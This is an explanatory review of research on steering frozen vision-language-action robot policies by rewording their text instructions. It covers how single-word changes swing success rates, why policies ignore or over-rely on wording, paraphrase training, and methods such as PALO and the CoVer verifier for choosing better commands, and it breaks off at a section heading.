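# Steering fixed robot policies through language instructions at deployment

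## What does it mean to steer a fixed robot policy with words?

In robotics, a policy is any rule that turns sensor readings into movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy in the form of a neural network that maps camera images and a text instruction to robot motions. Engineers train it on recordings of people operating robots, each with a short label such as "put the carrot on the plate". One network can then perform many tasks, and a person picks the task by typing or speaking a request. A frozen policy is one whose weights stay fixed, so people can run it but not retrain it.

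Steering means changing a frozen policy's behaviour from outside, and the text input is the easiest place to do it. A person or a second model takes the user's request (the original instruction) and passes a possibly different text (the command) to the policy. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) show why this is useful in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*. They gave a frozen policy controlling a robot arm an instruction to put a green cube in a blue basket and a red cube in an orange one. The policy succeeded in 56.7% of 30 rollouts (complete attempts at the task). With "put away the green cube and the red cube in similar color baskets", the success rate fell to 6.7%. The second request is vaguer, since neither basket is green or red, so some of the fall may come from real ambiguity. But the frozen policy already had the skill, because it succeeded 60.0% of the time when a learned system replaced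 the vague request with other commands.

### From a sentence to a motion

In the cube task, the network receives the current pictures from a wrist camera and a fixed camera, the position of the arm, and the text on every pass. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of motions covering the next H control steps. The arm executes only the first h steps, then the cycle repeats with new pictures. In the simulated tests of Jeong and colleagues, h was five steps, or a quarter of a second of movement. The person types the sentence once, but the network processes it again on every pass, so the person could change it between passes.

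Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual training objective as

max over θ of E[ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, a for an action chunk, o for the camera images and joint positions, and ℓ for the instruction, with the average running over the recorded demonstrations. In words: adjust the weights until the motions that the human operator made become as probable as possible, given the images and the label on the recording. The objective contains no term that makes two sentences with the same meaning produce the same motion. Any such agreement has to come from the data, or from the vision-language model (a network that earlier learned from images and text on the web) whose weights serve as the starting point.

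Three policies appear often in the steering literature. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model outputs seven numbers per movement. Its designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and reassigned 256 rarely used entries in a language model's vocabulary to represent them, so the model outputs a motion much as it would a word. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, replaces the bins with flow matching, a procedure that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of continuous motion. *π0* (2024) recommends this method for fast, dexterous work. π0.5 extends π0 with data from many more sources. In the first training phase, 97.6% of its examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. Black and colleagues also trained it to write out a subtask ("pick up the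 plate") before it computes the motion, so steering adds a second layer of words to the one already inside the model.

### Why not simply retrain it?

Sometimes users can't retrain a policy because they don't have access to its weights. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this case. It assumes that the user can send images and text to the policy and receive motions, but can't access its weights, gradients or internal activations. Lack of access to weights has become less of an obstacle since 2024, when *OpenVLA* described existing models as largely closed. OpenVLA's weights, code and training data are public, and Physical Intelligence has released weights for π0.

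Saving compute is a weaker reason to keep a policy fixed than it seems. Training OpenVLA took 64 GPUs for 14 days, but *OpenVLA* reports that the finished model can be adapted to a new task on a consumer graphics card. Adaptation does require someone to collect demonstrations with recorded motions on the robot.

The strongest argument for keeping the policy fixed seems to be that retraining can make it lose skills. Jeong and colleagues retrained a version of π0.5 on up to 50 of its own successful rollouts per task, all from simulated scenes with a changed background and camera position. Its success rate in those scenes rose from 51.2% to 60.6%. In the original scenes, which the policy had already mastered, the rate fell from 92.4% to 88.2%, and in the original scenes with extra objects on the table it fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. These results cover only one retraining method and one policy.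 Mixing in the policy's earlier training data might have reduced the loss, though a user who has only the finished weights often lacks that data.

### Steering as a decision problem

Jeong and colleagues model steering as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. In such a process, an agent observes a state and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward records how well things went. Unusually, they treat the frozen policy as part of the environment, along with the arm, the table and the cubes. The agent is only the model that looks at the current images and chooses the next command for the frozen policy. They call this model a language feedback policy.

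In the cube task, the state consists of the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the original instruction ℓ. Given this state, the language feedback policy outputs a command, such as "pick up the green cube". The frozen policy receives that command in place of the user's instruction and returns an action chunk. The arm executes the first few motions, which may lift the cube or let it slip, and the process repeats from the new state. When the rollout ends, the reward is 1 if both cubes are in the baskets the user named and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the language feedback policy with the highest expected reward, which here equals the success rate.

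The reward depends on the original instruction and on what happened on the table, not on the command. A command may therefore describe the scene oddly, or mention only one of the two cubes, and still earn full reward. In their version of the problem, Shodiev and colleagues allow only commands whose meaning is consistent with the user's instruction. They also choose the command once, from the first image, and keep it for the whole rollout. Each command then corresponds to one fixed policy among the many that the frozen weights already contain, and steering means choosing one of them. This is open-loop steering, because the command is set before the robot moves. Closed-loop steering updates the command as the scene changes, which the full decision process allows.

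Both versions need a measure of what a choice of words gained. Jeong and colleagues define the language improvement of a sequence of commands c, for an original instruction ℓ in a scene e, as

Δ(ℓ, e, c) = E[ r(ξ; ℓ) | c, e ] − E[ r(ξ; ℓ) | ℓ, e ]

Here ξ is the rollout and r is its reward. The left-hand term is the policy's success rate when it receives the commands, and the right-hand term is its success rate given the original instruction throughout.

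Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm sorts the cubes in 12 of 20 rollouts under the original instruction and in 17 of 20 when it first receives "put the green cube in the blue basket" and then "put the red cube in the orange basket". The success rates are 60% and 85%, so Δ is 25 percentage points. If another pair of commands yields 9 successes in 20, its Δ is −15 points, and using it would be harmful steering because the robot does worse than under the original instruction. These estimates are rough because there are so few rollouts, and the standard error on the 25-point gain is about 14 points.

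The same gain of 25 points is also a 42% relative improvement, and published results do not always use the same unit. Jeong and colleagues report that their complete system improves a frozen policy by 65.0% on a real robot. That figure is relative, since the average success rate on the four training tasks, in their ordinary form, rose from 50.0% to 82.5%, or 32.5 points. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, use a related quantity called oracle headroom, the success rate under the best wording a search can find minus the rate under the task's standard wording. It estimates how much a perfect rewriter could raise the success rate on that task.

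The original instruction is always one of the available commands, so a perfect chooser could never do worse than no steering. A learned chooser can do worse, because it learns from limited trials and may encounter scenes unlike those it trained on. This risk is why there is interest in refusal, where the steering system passes on the original instruction unchanged.

Jeong and colleagues give three reasons why the best chooser is hard to find. One is that there are too many possible sentences to test. With only 16 candidate wordings at each of ten moments in a rollout, there are 16^10, or about a trillion, possible sequences, and measuring the improvement from any one of them takes dozens of rollouts.

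People cannot tell from reading an instruction what motion it will produce. Shodiev and colleagues give the example of "put bread on plate", which may fail where "pick up the brown round object and put it on the yellow plate" succeeds, although most people would call the shorter request clearer. They also describe the opposite case, language aliasing, in which different sentences produce nearly the same motions, so a search can use up its rollouts on changes in wording that barely affect what the robot does.

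Some behaviours cannot be produced by any instruction. The policy may not respond to its text input, or it may never have learned the motion, as when someone asks a robot that has only learned to pick things up and put them down to pour from a cup. It is hard to tell whether a behaviour is impossible to prompt or the right command has not been found yet, because in both cases every command tried so far has failed. Learned prompts that are not words, or direct edits to the motions, can sometimes produce behaviours that instructions cannot.

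### The simulated test beds

A search over commands needs hundreds or thousands of rollouts, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced 130 simulated tabletop tasks, such as "put the moka pot on the stove", for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Steering studies use it simply to test whether the robot completes a task, which the simulator checks automatically.

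Current policies score close to the maximum on parts of LIBERO, so several groups have built perturbed versions. LIBERO-OOD, which Jeong and colleagues use and extend, adds unfamiliar objects, new backgrounds and camera positions, and reworded instructions to ten of the longer tasks. LIBERO-PRO changes objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. LIBERO-Plus tests ten VLAs under similar changes, and Watts and Cui report that rewording the instructions alone lowered the models' scores by 14 to 50 points.

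The "OOD" in such names stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations a model was trained on, so the same scene can be OOD for one model and not for another. Jeong and colleagues trained their language feedback policy on scenes with a shifted camera. Those scenes are in distribution for that policy but out of distribution for the frozen π0.5 it instructs, which was trained on the ordinary LIBERO view. The reverse is true of scenes with the ordinary view.

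SIMPLER, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), simulates two common laboratory set-ups, a Google robot and a small WidowX arm, with camera angles, object sizes and textures matched to the real ones. Tests in it run about seven times faster than on the physical robot. Watts and Cui study a version of π0 on WidowX tasks, four included in SIMPLER and 16 that they assembled from its parts. Success in simulation is evidence about the real robot, but a simulated arm may respond to a phrase differently from the physical one, and only hardware tests like the one with the cubes can show whether it does.

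### From naming tasks to choosing words

The idea of using a language model to choose among a fixed set of robot skills took shape in 2022. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a kitchen robot with a library of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge". Given a request, a large language model estimates how likely each label is to be a useful next step. A separate function, learned from the robot's experience, estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds its label to the text and repeats until the best next step is "done". Over 101 requests in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. SayCan received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues,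 2022) added this by giving the language model short texts on whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. In 120 kitchen tests, some with people deliberately disturbing the robot, this raised the average success rate from SayCan's 30.8% to 60.4%. People supplied the object descriptions in those tests, so the gain assumes very accurate object recognition. Huang and colleagues add that the system is limited by its low-level skills, even with better planning.

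The next step was to let a bystander's words replace the planner's. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one network to issue short spoken-style instructions to a second network that moved a pair of robot arms. A person watching could say "move a bit to the left", and that sentence replaced the first network's output. The corrections raised the success rate by 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, depending on the stage, and by 15 to 25 points in plate cleaning, with 20 trials per evaluation. The team then retrained the instructing network on the recorded corrections and left the moving network frozen. Afterwards the robot made many of the corrections without help, and most of the gain remained. This is nearly the present form of closed-loop language steering, except that Shi and colleagues had built the moving network to be steered. Its training data for bag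 packing held about 1,200 different phrases, including corrections that operators had recorded because earlier versions of the robot needed them. Even with a person giving near-ideal instructions, the robot's success rate was far from perfect, which the team attributed to the limits of the moving network.

All three systems decide what the robot should do next and name it. The later work on frozen VLAs starts with a settled task and looks for the wording that the policy responds to. Watts and Cui draw this contrast between SayCan and Inner Monologue and their own method. With access to the weights, one can also change the policy to suit the words. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels in robot data are too few and too uniform for a policy to learn a wide range of commands, and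 they expand about 38,000 labels into nearly two million before training.

The effect of wording was already visible in SayCan's control experiments. Ahn and colleagues passed 15 simple one-step requests directly to a policy trained on their skill labels, and it completed none of them. They then replaced each request with the known label, or sequence of labels, that a sentence-comparison model rated closest in meaning, and the same kind of policy completed 60%.

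## Why does the wording change what the robot does?

The most detailed measurements come from Watts and Cui, who worked entirely in simulation. They tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned (trained further) on LIBERO, and a version of π0 that other researchers had fine-tuned on WidowX demonstrations. Those researchers had included several phrasings of each task, the usual way to make a policy less sensitive to wording, so any sensitivity the π0 version still shows remains despite that training.

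### What one word can change

Watts and Cui looked for single-edit swings, which are phrasings of one task that differ by one edit and produce significantly different success rates. A vision-language model wrote many rephrasings of each task, and the simulated robot attempted the task with each one. A language model then used the scores to propose small sets of phrases that differed by one edit. Watts and Cui ran 72 rollouts for each π0 phrase, three on each of 24 fixed object arrangements, and 50 for each π0.5 phrase, one per arrangement. They tested the phrases in a set on the same arrangements with the same random seeds, so differences in difficulty between scenes mostly cancel out. They kept a set if the success rates of its best and worst phrases differed at p < 0.05 in a two-proportion z test. For π0.5, the gap also had to be at least 18 percentage points.

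They reported 26 sets for π0 and 15 for π0.5. In one of the LIBERO sets, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of rollouts with "fire up the stove" and in 6% with "turn on the stove". In another, "switch on the stove" gave 100% and "switch on the hot plate" gave 2%. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points for π0 and 56 points for π0.5. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. The network receives text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and capitalizing a letter can change the tokens.

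Generic words such as "can", "dish", "drink" and "thing" did worse than the everyday name of the object, even when that name never appeared in the training labels. The effects of colour words were less predictable. Adding "purple" to the eggplant raised π0's success rate by 61 points on one task, from 8% to 69%, and lowered it by 30 points on another. A colour tended to help π0 with nouns missing from its training labels ("black keyboard", +42 points) and to hurt with nouns that were in them ("yellow plate", −22 points). In the LIBERO sets, adding a colour only lowered success.

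### How much of this could be chance?

Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons. A 5% threshold would flag about 21 of those pairs even if wording made no difference.

This objection doesn't undermine the largest swings. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0001. With 50 rollouts per phrase, any gap above roughly 39 points is still significant. The stove examples and the 56-point drop from "dish" are well above that. The 20-point drop from calling a LIBERO bowl "black" falls short, as would other swings of that size for π0.5.

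The overall rates are more informative than the individual examples. Among tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning set, 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing of at least 18 points, far more than chance would give. Among tasks outside the set, 5% did, about what the test would produce if wording had no effect. A few of those swings may still be real, because the 18-point minimum and the shared arrangements should push the false-alarm rate somewhat below 5%. But the swing search alone is not evidence that single words matter to π0.5 on tasks it was not fine-tuned on.

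Watts and Cui also removed eight of the 23 significant π0.5 sets by hand because the losing phrase could have referred to more than one object in the scene, so its failures might reflect real ambiguity. This was a sensible precaution, but it depends on the judgement of people who knew the results.

### The best wording a search can find

Single-edit swings show that wording matters, but not how much a better choice of words could gain. For that Watts and Cui use oracle headroom:

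H_t = max over ℓ in L_t of S_t(ℓ) − S_t(ℓ_t)

Here t is a task, ℓ_t its standard wording, L_t the set of rephrasings that keep the goal the same, and S_t(ℓ) the policy's success rate under wording ℓ. Any search gives an estimate of the headroom, which may be larger than the estimate.

Their search ran for three rounds. In each, a vision-language model proposed 16 rephrasings after seeing the scores of all earlier ones. For π0, they tested each phrase in 36 rollouts, or about 1,700 rollouts per task. The highest of 48 noisy scores is usually partly luck, so they retested the winning phrase 12 times on each of the 24 arrangements. The headroom was the same on the six arrangements that the search had never used.

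Watts and Cui compared π0's performance on five tasks whose nouns all appear in the WidowX training labels with its performance on seven that contain at least one unfamiliar noun. The success rates of the two groups differed by 21 points under the standard wording, but by only 3 under the best wording found. They conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise is due to how the instructions are phrased.

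Their own π0.5 results support this much less. The table gives success rates on LIBERO. "Convoluted" instructions are deliberately overcomplicated rephrasings that Watts and Cui call adversarial.

| π0.5 on LIBERO | Standard wording | Convoluted wording | Best wording found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks in the fine-tuning set | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| 18 tasks outside it | 52% | 48% | 66% |

Better wording narrows the gap between the two groups only from 45 points to 33. This result probably differs from π0's because "unfamiliar" means something different in each case. An unfamiliar WidowX task contains a new noun but may need a motion that the policy already knows, in which case a better noun can fix the problem. The unfamiliar LIBERO tasks were missing from fine-tuning, so better wording may not be enough.

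Evidence from physical robots is more limited. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) saw π0 and π0.5 perform inconsistently on a real arm as the phrasing varied, but they also moved the objects between rollouts and did not measure the effect of wording separately. The cube-sorting test by Jeong and colleagues isolates the effect of wording better, but it compares only one pair of instructions.

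### Policies that do the same thing whatever the text

Other studies seem to point the opposite way. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm still went for the salad dressing with nearly the same movements. They argue that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised motions, since the test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects start. The nonsense test is an illustration, not a measured success rate, and the paper is unclear about ordinary paraphrases. Its introduction reports severe sensitivity to minimal rewording, while its results section describes an apparent stability that the team attributes to overfitting.

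In larger tests, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025, *LIBERO-Plus*) found that rewriting the instructions lowered the success rates of ten models by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. New camera positions and new starting poses for the arm lowered them far more. Some rewrites were extreme, such as one that asked the robot to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" instead of to push the plate.

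Fei and colleagues then checked whether the models used the instruction at all. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, succeeded almost as often on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking up different objects. When the researchers changed the instruction and the goal from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually carried out the original task. The researchers conclude that such models behave as if they had no language input.

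This is too strong as a general claim. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also tested blank instructions on LIBERO. Success rates fell from 94.2% to 25.2% for π0 and from 95.2% to 50.1% for π0.5, so both were using the text. Shuffling the words left π0 at 89.4% and π0.5 at 95.2%, so the policies seem to rely much more on which words are present than on their order. Fei and colleagues rejected the explanation that models pick out keywords, because replacing object names with descriptions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the same kind of replacement cut π0 to 7.4% and π0.5 to 30.4%.

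### When does wording matter?

Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where training has taught it to, which is one way to reconcile these findings. Convoluted wording lowered π0.5's score by 50 points on tasks in its fine-tuning set but made no measurable difference on the others, where the standard, natural and convoluted phrasings scored 52%, 50% and 48%. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The best wording found still raised the score on the unfamiliar tasks by 14 points, so wording has some effect there. And nonsense text made no difference on the salad dressing task, even though that task is one of LIBERO's standard training tasks.

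The effect of rewording an instruction depends on whether the scene already makes the task clear. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving policies an instruction that belonged to another task in the same scene. If a policy still completed the scene's usual task, it did not need the instruction. Across three policies and four groups of LIBERO tasks, paraphrasing lowered success only where success depended on the instruction.

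The original OpenVLA needed the instruction for nearly all tasks, and on one group of tasks a single paraphrase lowered its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Paraphrases lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene. Because the images there don't show which task to do, the policy's success depends entirely on the instruction.

Rewording an instruction can make a large difference if training has linked particular words to particular motions and the scene allows more than one task. If the scene allows only one task, almost any wording works. If training never linked the words to a motion, rewording does little on average, though a long search may still find a better instruction. All three cases can occur with the same policy on different tasks, so an average "language robustness" score is not very informative.

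Such averages also depend on how the instructions are reworded. *LIBERO-Para* is a benchmark that changes the action words and object names in LIBERO-Goal instructions. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that score 97% to 99% on the standard wording score 46% to 76% on it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports 51% to 82% for another set of models, and warns that any single robustness figure depends on the type of rewording. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 33 points on *LIBERO-Para* but only 10.4 on Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which keep every object's name. Renaming objects therefore seems to cause most of the drop, which fits the results for "dish" and "hot plate".

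Some paraphrases also change the task. One member of Li's team judged that 78 of 240 did so, though an automatic judge had rated them all equivalent to the original instructions. Excluding them did not change the measured drops in performance much, but benchmarks that rely only on automatic checking may count some correct behaviour as failure.

### Too few labels

One proposed cause is the lack of variety in the instructions that policies train on. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited several widely used robot datasets and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. RT-1, a large collection of kitchen demonstrations, has 3.7 million instructions, with 577 distinct sentences and 49 different words. LIBERO has 112 distinct instructions. BridgeData, the source of the WidowX demonstrations, is more varied, with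 11,693 distinct sentences. By comparison, 99.8% of the instructions are unique in Alpaca, a dataset for training language models to follow instructions.

Some of the repetition is harmless, since a robot needs many demonstrations of each task and they share a label, but that does not explain why the vocabulary has only 49 words. Negation appears in fewer than 1% of the commands, so the data contains few requests like "the apple that is not rotten".

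Wanna and colleagues trained no policies, so their audit cannot show that narrow labels cause sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues tested this by training the original OpenVLA a little further on its existing demonstrations, with paraphrased instructions in place of the single fixed sentence per task. Before this training, using a paraphrase lowered the policy's score by 38 points. Afterward, the policy scored 2 points higher with the paraphrase than with the standard sentence. A control policy given the same amount of extra training on the standard sentences still scored 32 points lower with the paraphrase, so the gain came from the varied wording rather than the additional training.

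The cause inside the network is less clear. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the policy still identifies the task correctly after a rewording. They compared a policy's motions for a paraphrase with its motions for the ten standard LIBERO-Goal instructions. The closest match was the right task 94% of the time for π0.5 and 68% for a smaller model called VLA-Adapter, compared with 10% for guessing.

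They then ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase but, just before the last stage of computing the motion, replaced its language network's output with the output for the standard wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. A paraphrase seems to shift the internal signal but leave the task recognisable, while the part that produces motions has learned to work only with the unshifted signal. This direct test covers one small policy, and the shift may matter less in larger ones.

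Robot training may also weaken the network's representation of word meanings. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, compared seven VLAs with the vision-language models they started from. After robot training, 11 of 12 object properties were harder to predict from the network's internal response to the object's name, though all could still be predicted better than chance. Xu did not test whether this loss makes policies more sensitive to wording.

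### Pictures that outweigh text

Zhan and colleagues add a second cause. Camera images carry dense detail and an instruction carries only a few words, so training mostly strengthens the response to images. The policy then defaults to the motion that usually goes with the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions reached 44.6% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for the same model trained with them, which shows that a policy can learn from some training data with little use of language. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes robot arms that drift towards the object from the familiar task when asked for a different one.

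This explains well why policies ignore instructions, but it explains the cost of paraphrases less well. Zhan and colleagues tested a correction that should help if images were drowning out the text. It computes a score for each possible motion twice, with and without the instruction, and enlarges the difference:

corrected score = s(a | o, ∅) + γ · [ s(a | o, ℓ) − s(a | o, ∅) ], with γ > 1

Here a is the motion, o the images, ℓ the instruction, and ∅ no instruction. On reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, the correction raised π0's average success rate from 45.1% to 49.3% and π0.5's from 75.6% to 76.4%. Training π0 on paraphrases instead of applying the correction raised its average to 66.8%, so most of π0's recoverable loss in success rate came from narrow labels.

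When ℓ is blank, the two scores in the bracket should be the same, so the correction should do nothing, yet π0's success rate rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. Some of the method's benefit must come from something other than the correction, perhaps a difference in training.

### Words as pointers to remembered places

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, come closest to explaining both kinds of behaviour at once. They asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the location of the scene's original task, as Fei and colleagues had found. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most rollouts, π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but went to where the requested object had been during training, even if it had since been moved. These models use the instruction more to recall a stored location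 than to find the object in the picture.

In π0.5, the instruction influences the motion by two routes that can be blocked separately, one through the network's processing of the image and one direct. When the target object was moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts. The policy can use words to locate an object, but it often goes to the remembered location instead.

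If an instruction works like a key that either fits a learned behaviour or doesn't, that might explain why changing one word can cut success from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so this explanation is an inference. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another policy, GR00T-N1.6. In rearranged scenes, the policy was right 100% of the time when instructions named a position and 5% when they named a colour, because "red" triggered a learned downward movement wherever the red object was.

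### What training on paraphrases fixes

The standard remedy is to train on varied wording, which works well for policies with very narrow labels. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this training took about an hour, and its benefit carried over to phrasings withheld from training. The policy also remained as dependent on the instruction as before, which is important because a policy could become insensitive to rewording by ignoring the text.

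In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026), Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos found a partial gain from training policies on several Greek phrasings of each task. Policies trained on one phrasing per task lost between 14 and 31 points when a different translator had worded the request, while those trained on seven lost between 11 and 13 points. There were only three training runs of each kind, too few for a conventional significance test to confirm the difference.

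Paraphrase training helps less when a policy has already trained on broad data. It left π0.5's average on the reworded instructions of Zhan and colleagues unchanged, at 75.6%. Descriptions that avoid an object's usual name stayed hard, with π0 rising from 7.4% to 28.0% and π0.5 only from 30.4% to 31.4%. Watts and Cui estimate that paraphrase training gave their π0 a 20% relative improvement on naturally worded requests, yet the word "purple" made a 61-point difference in that same policy.

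Yin and Zhang fed the policy a separate, more stable encoding of the instruction and retrained the part that produces motions, using only the standard sentences. VLA-Adapter's score on *LIBERO-Para* rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, while π0.5's rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

Someone with only a frozen policy cannot use either remedy. However, many of the remaining swings follow patterns, such as the advantage of plain everyday names, and Watts and Cui turned these patterns into rules for rewriting requests before they reach the policy.

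## How can a better command be chosen without trying it on the task?

Watts and Cui's search for the best wording took about 1,700 simulated rollouts per task. On a physical arm, at a minute per rollout, that would take more than a day for one request. Several groups have therefore looked for faster ways to judge a command, using a few recorded demonstrations of the task, a network trained to tell whether a motion fits an instruction, or the policy's responses to different wordings on other tasks.

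### Matching a few demonstrations

*Policy Adaptation via Language Optimization* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version of this idea, a method called PALO. Suppose a policy fails when someone asks it to put a mushroom in a pot and then sweep some mints to the right. The person demonstrates the task five times by controlling the arm remotely. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, uses a picture of the scene to propose 15 ways to break the task into steps. Each step pairs a high-level instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the pot", with low-level ones, such as "move the gripper left".

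PALO compares these breakdowns using only the recordings, so the robot doesn't move. For every moment of a demonstration, it gives the policy the recorded camera image and the instruction that would apply at that point, and compares the policy's motion with the operator's. The cost of a breakdown c is

cost(c) = Σ over τ of min over u of Σ over t of ‖ a_t − π(s_t, c_u(t)) ‖²

where τ is a demonstration, a_t the operator's motion at time t and s_t the camera image. The recordings do not show where one step ends and the next begins, so u stands for one way of dividing the demonstration into steps, and c_u(t) is the instruction which that division assigns to time t. PALO tries 20,000 random divisions, keeps the best one for each demonstration, and chooses the breakdown with the lowest total cost. The whole calculation takes about eight minutes.

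Myers and colleagues tested PALO on a WidowX arm with eight tasks that were not in its training data, such as pouring almonds from a scoop. It succeeded in 71% of trials, with ten trials per task. The best policy tested without demonstrations, the much larger RT-2-X, succeeded in 26%.

That comparison mixes different policies and different amounts of information, so tests with PALO's own policy are better evidence about the effect of the wording. Averaged over the eight tasks, the policy succeeded in 10% of trials with the original instruction, 24% with a single GPT-4o breakdown unchecked against the demonstrations, and 71% with the breakdown that best matched them. So most of the gain came from finding a plan that this policy could carry out, not just a sensible one.

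Retraining Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, on the same five demonstrations lowered its success rate from 21% to 10%, probably because five examples are too few to adjust so many weights. On one sweeping task, Octo needed at least 80 demonstrations to match what PALO achieved with five.

The result depends on how Myers and colleagues trained the policy. They added low-level instructions to its training data, generated automatically from the arm's recorded movements. When they removed these instructions at deployment, success fell to 30%. A policy trained only on labels like "put carrot on plate" may not be able to follow "move the gripper left". PALO also fixes its plan in advance. The robot switches to the next low-level instruction every eight steps, whether or not the last one worked, so it may not recover from a missed grasp.

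A further weakness is that the cost measures how well the policy imitates a person in situations that the person reached, not whether the policy completes the task on its own. A command can therefore improve the imitation without improving task success. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes an experiment with a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that takes the place of words, fitted to ten demonstrations per task on a frozen π0.5. The prompt fitted the demonstrations equally well on three tasks. It raised the success rate on two of them, where the policy alone succeeded 5% of the time, but lowered it on the third, opening a drawer, where the policy alone succeeded 30% of the time.

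Watts and Cui scored phrases by how closely the policy's opening and closing of the gripper matched recorded demonstrations, and compared those scores with success in simulated rollouts. Among phrasings of the same task, the correlation was 0.54, so the score explained a little under a third of the variation in success. PALO compares the whole motion, not only the gripper, so its measure may predict success better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

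### A verifier for words and motions

PALO needs new demonstrations for every new task. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, avoid this by training one network, a verifier called CoVer, to score how well a motion fits an instruction. They call the complete system CoVer-VLA.

Because π0 starts from random numbers, the same picture and instruction can produce a different action chunk each time, and one of many candidates is likely to be better than the first. Kwok and colleagues measured how much better, using 1,000 moments from the BridgeData demonstrations. At each moment they generated k candidate motions and recorded the error of whichever one came closest to what the human operator did. The error followed a power law:

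log e ≈ log a + b · log k, or equivalently e ≈ a · k^b

Here a is the error with one candidate and b is a negative number fitted to the data. If b were −0.1 (an invented value), each doubling of the number of candidates would cut the error by about 7%. Going from 16 candidates to 32 would then cut the error by the same percentage as going from one to two, but would take 16 additional candidates instead of one.

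Rewording the instruction produced better candidates than repeatedly sampling motions from one wording, because different words push the policy towards motions it would rarely produce from a single sentence. Combining the two methods worked best. But the power law assumes perfect selection with access to the right answer. When CoVer chose among the candidates, the error fell from 0.166 with one candidate to 0.149 with four, and only to 0.147 with sixteen.

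#### Training the verifier

Robot datasets contain almost only successful demonstrations, so they provide no examples of a motion that fails to match its instruction. Kwok and colleagues solve this with contrastive learning, which treats the correct motion for one example as a wrong motion for all the others. Part of the verifier turns the picture and instruction of example i into a list of numbers, f_i. Another part does the same for the action chunk of example j, together with the arm's recent movements, to give a_j. The score s_ij is the inner product of the two lists, which is high when they point in the same direction. For each example in a batch of B, training reduces

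− log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ over j of exp(s_ij) ]

This quantity is small when the picture and instruction match their own motion much better than they match the other B − 1 motions in the batch. A second term does the same for each motion, comparing it with the instructions in the batch. Each batch held 32,768 examples. Kwok and colleagues also added 16 artificial rephrasings of each instruction so that the verifier would learn to connect differently worded requests with the same motion.

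This training may not prepare the verifier well for deployment. Most of the wrong motions in a training batch come from other scenes and tasks, while at deployment the verifier has to rank motions that one policy has proposed for one scene, which are much more alike. Even on the easier problem of telling correct motions from random ones, about a quarter of the motions that CoVer accepted were wrong.

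#### Choosing the wording and the motion together

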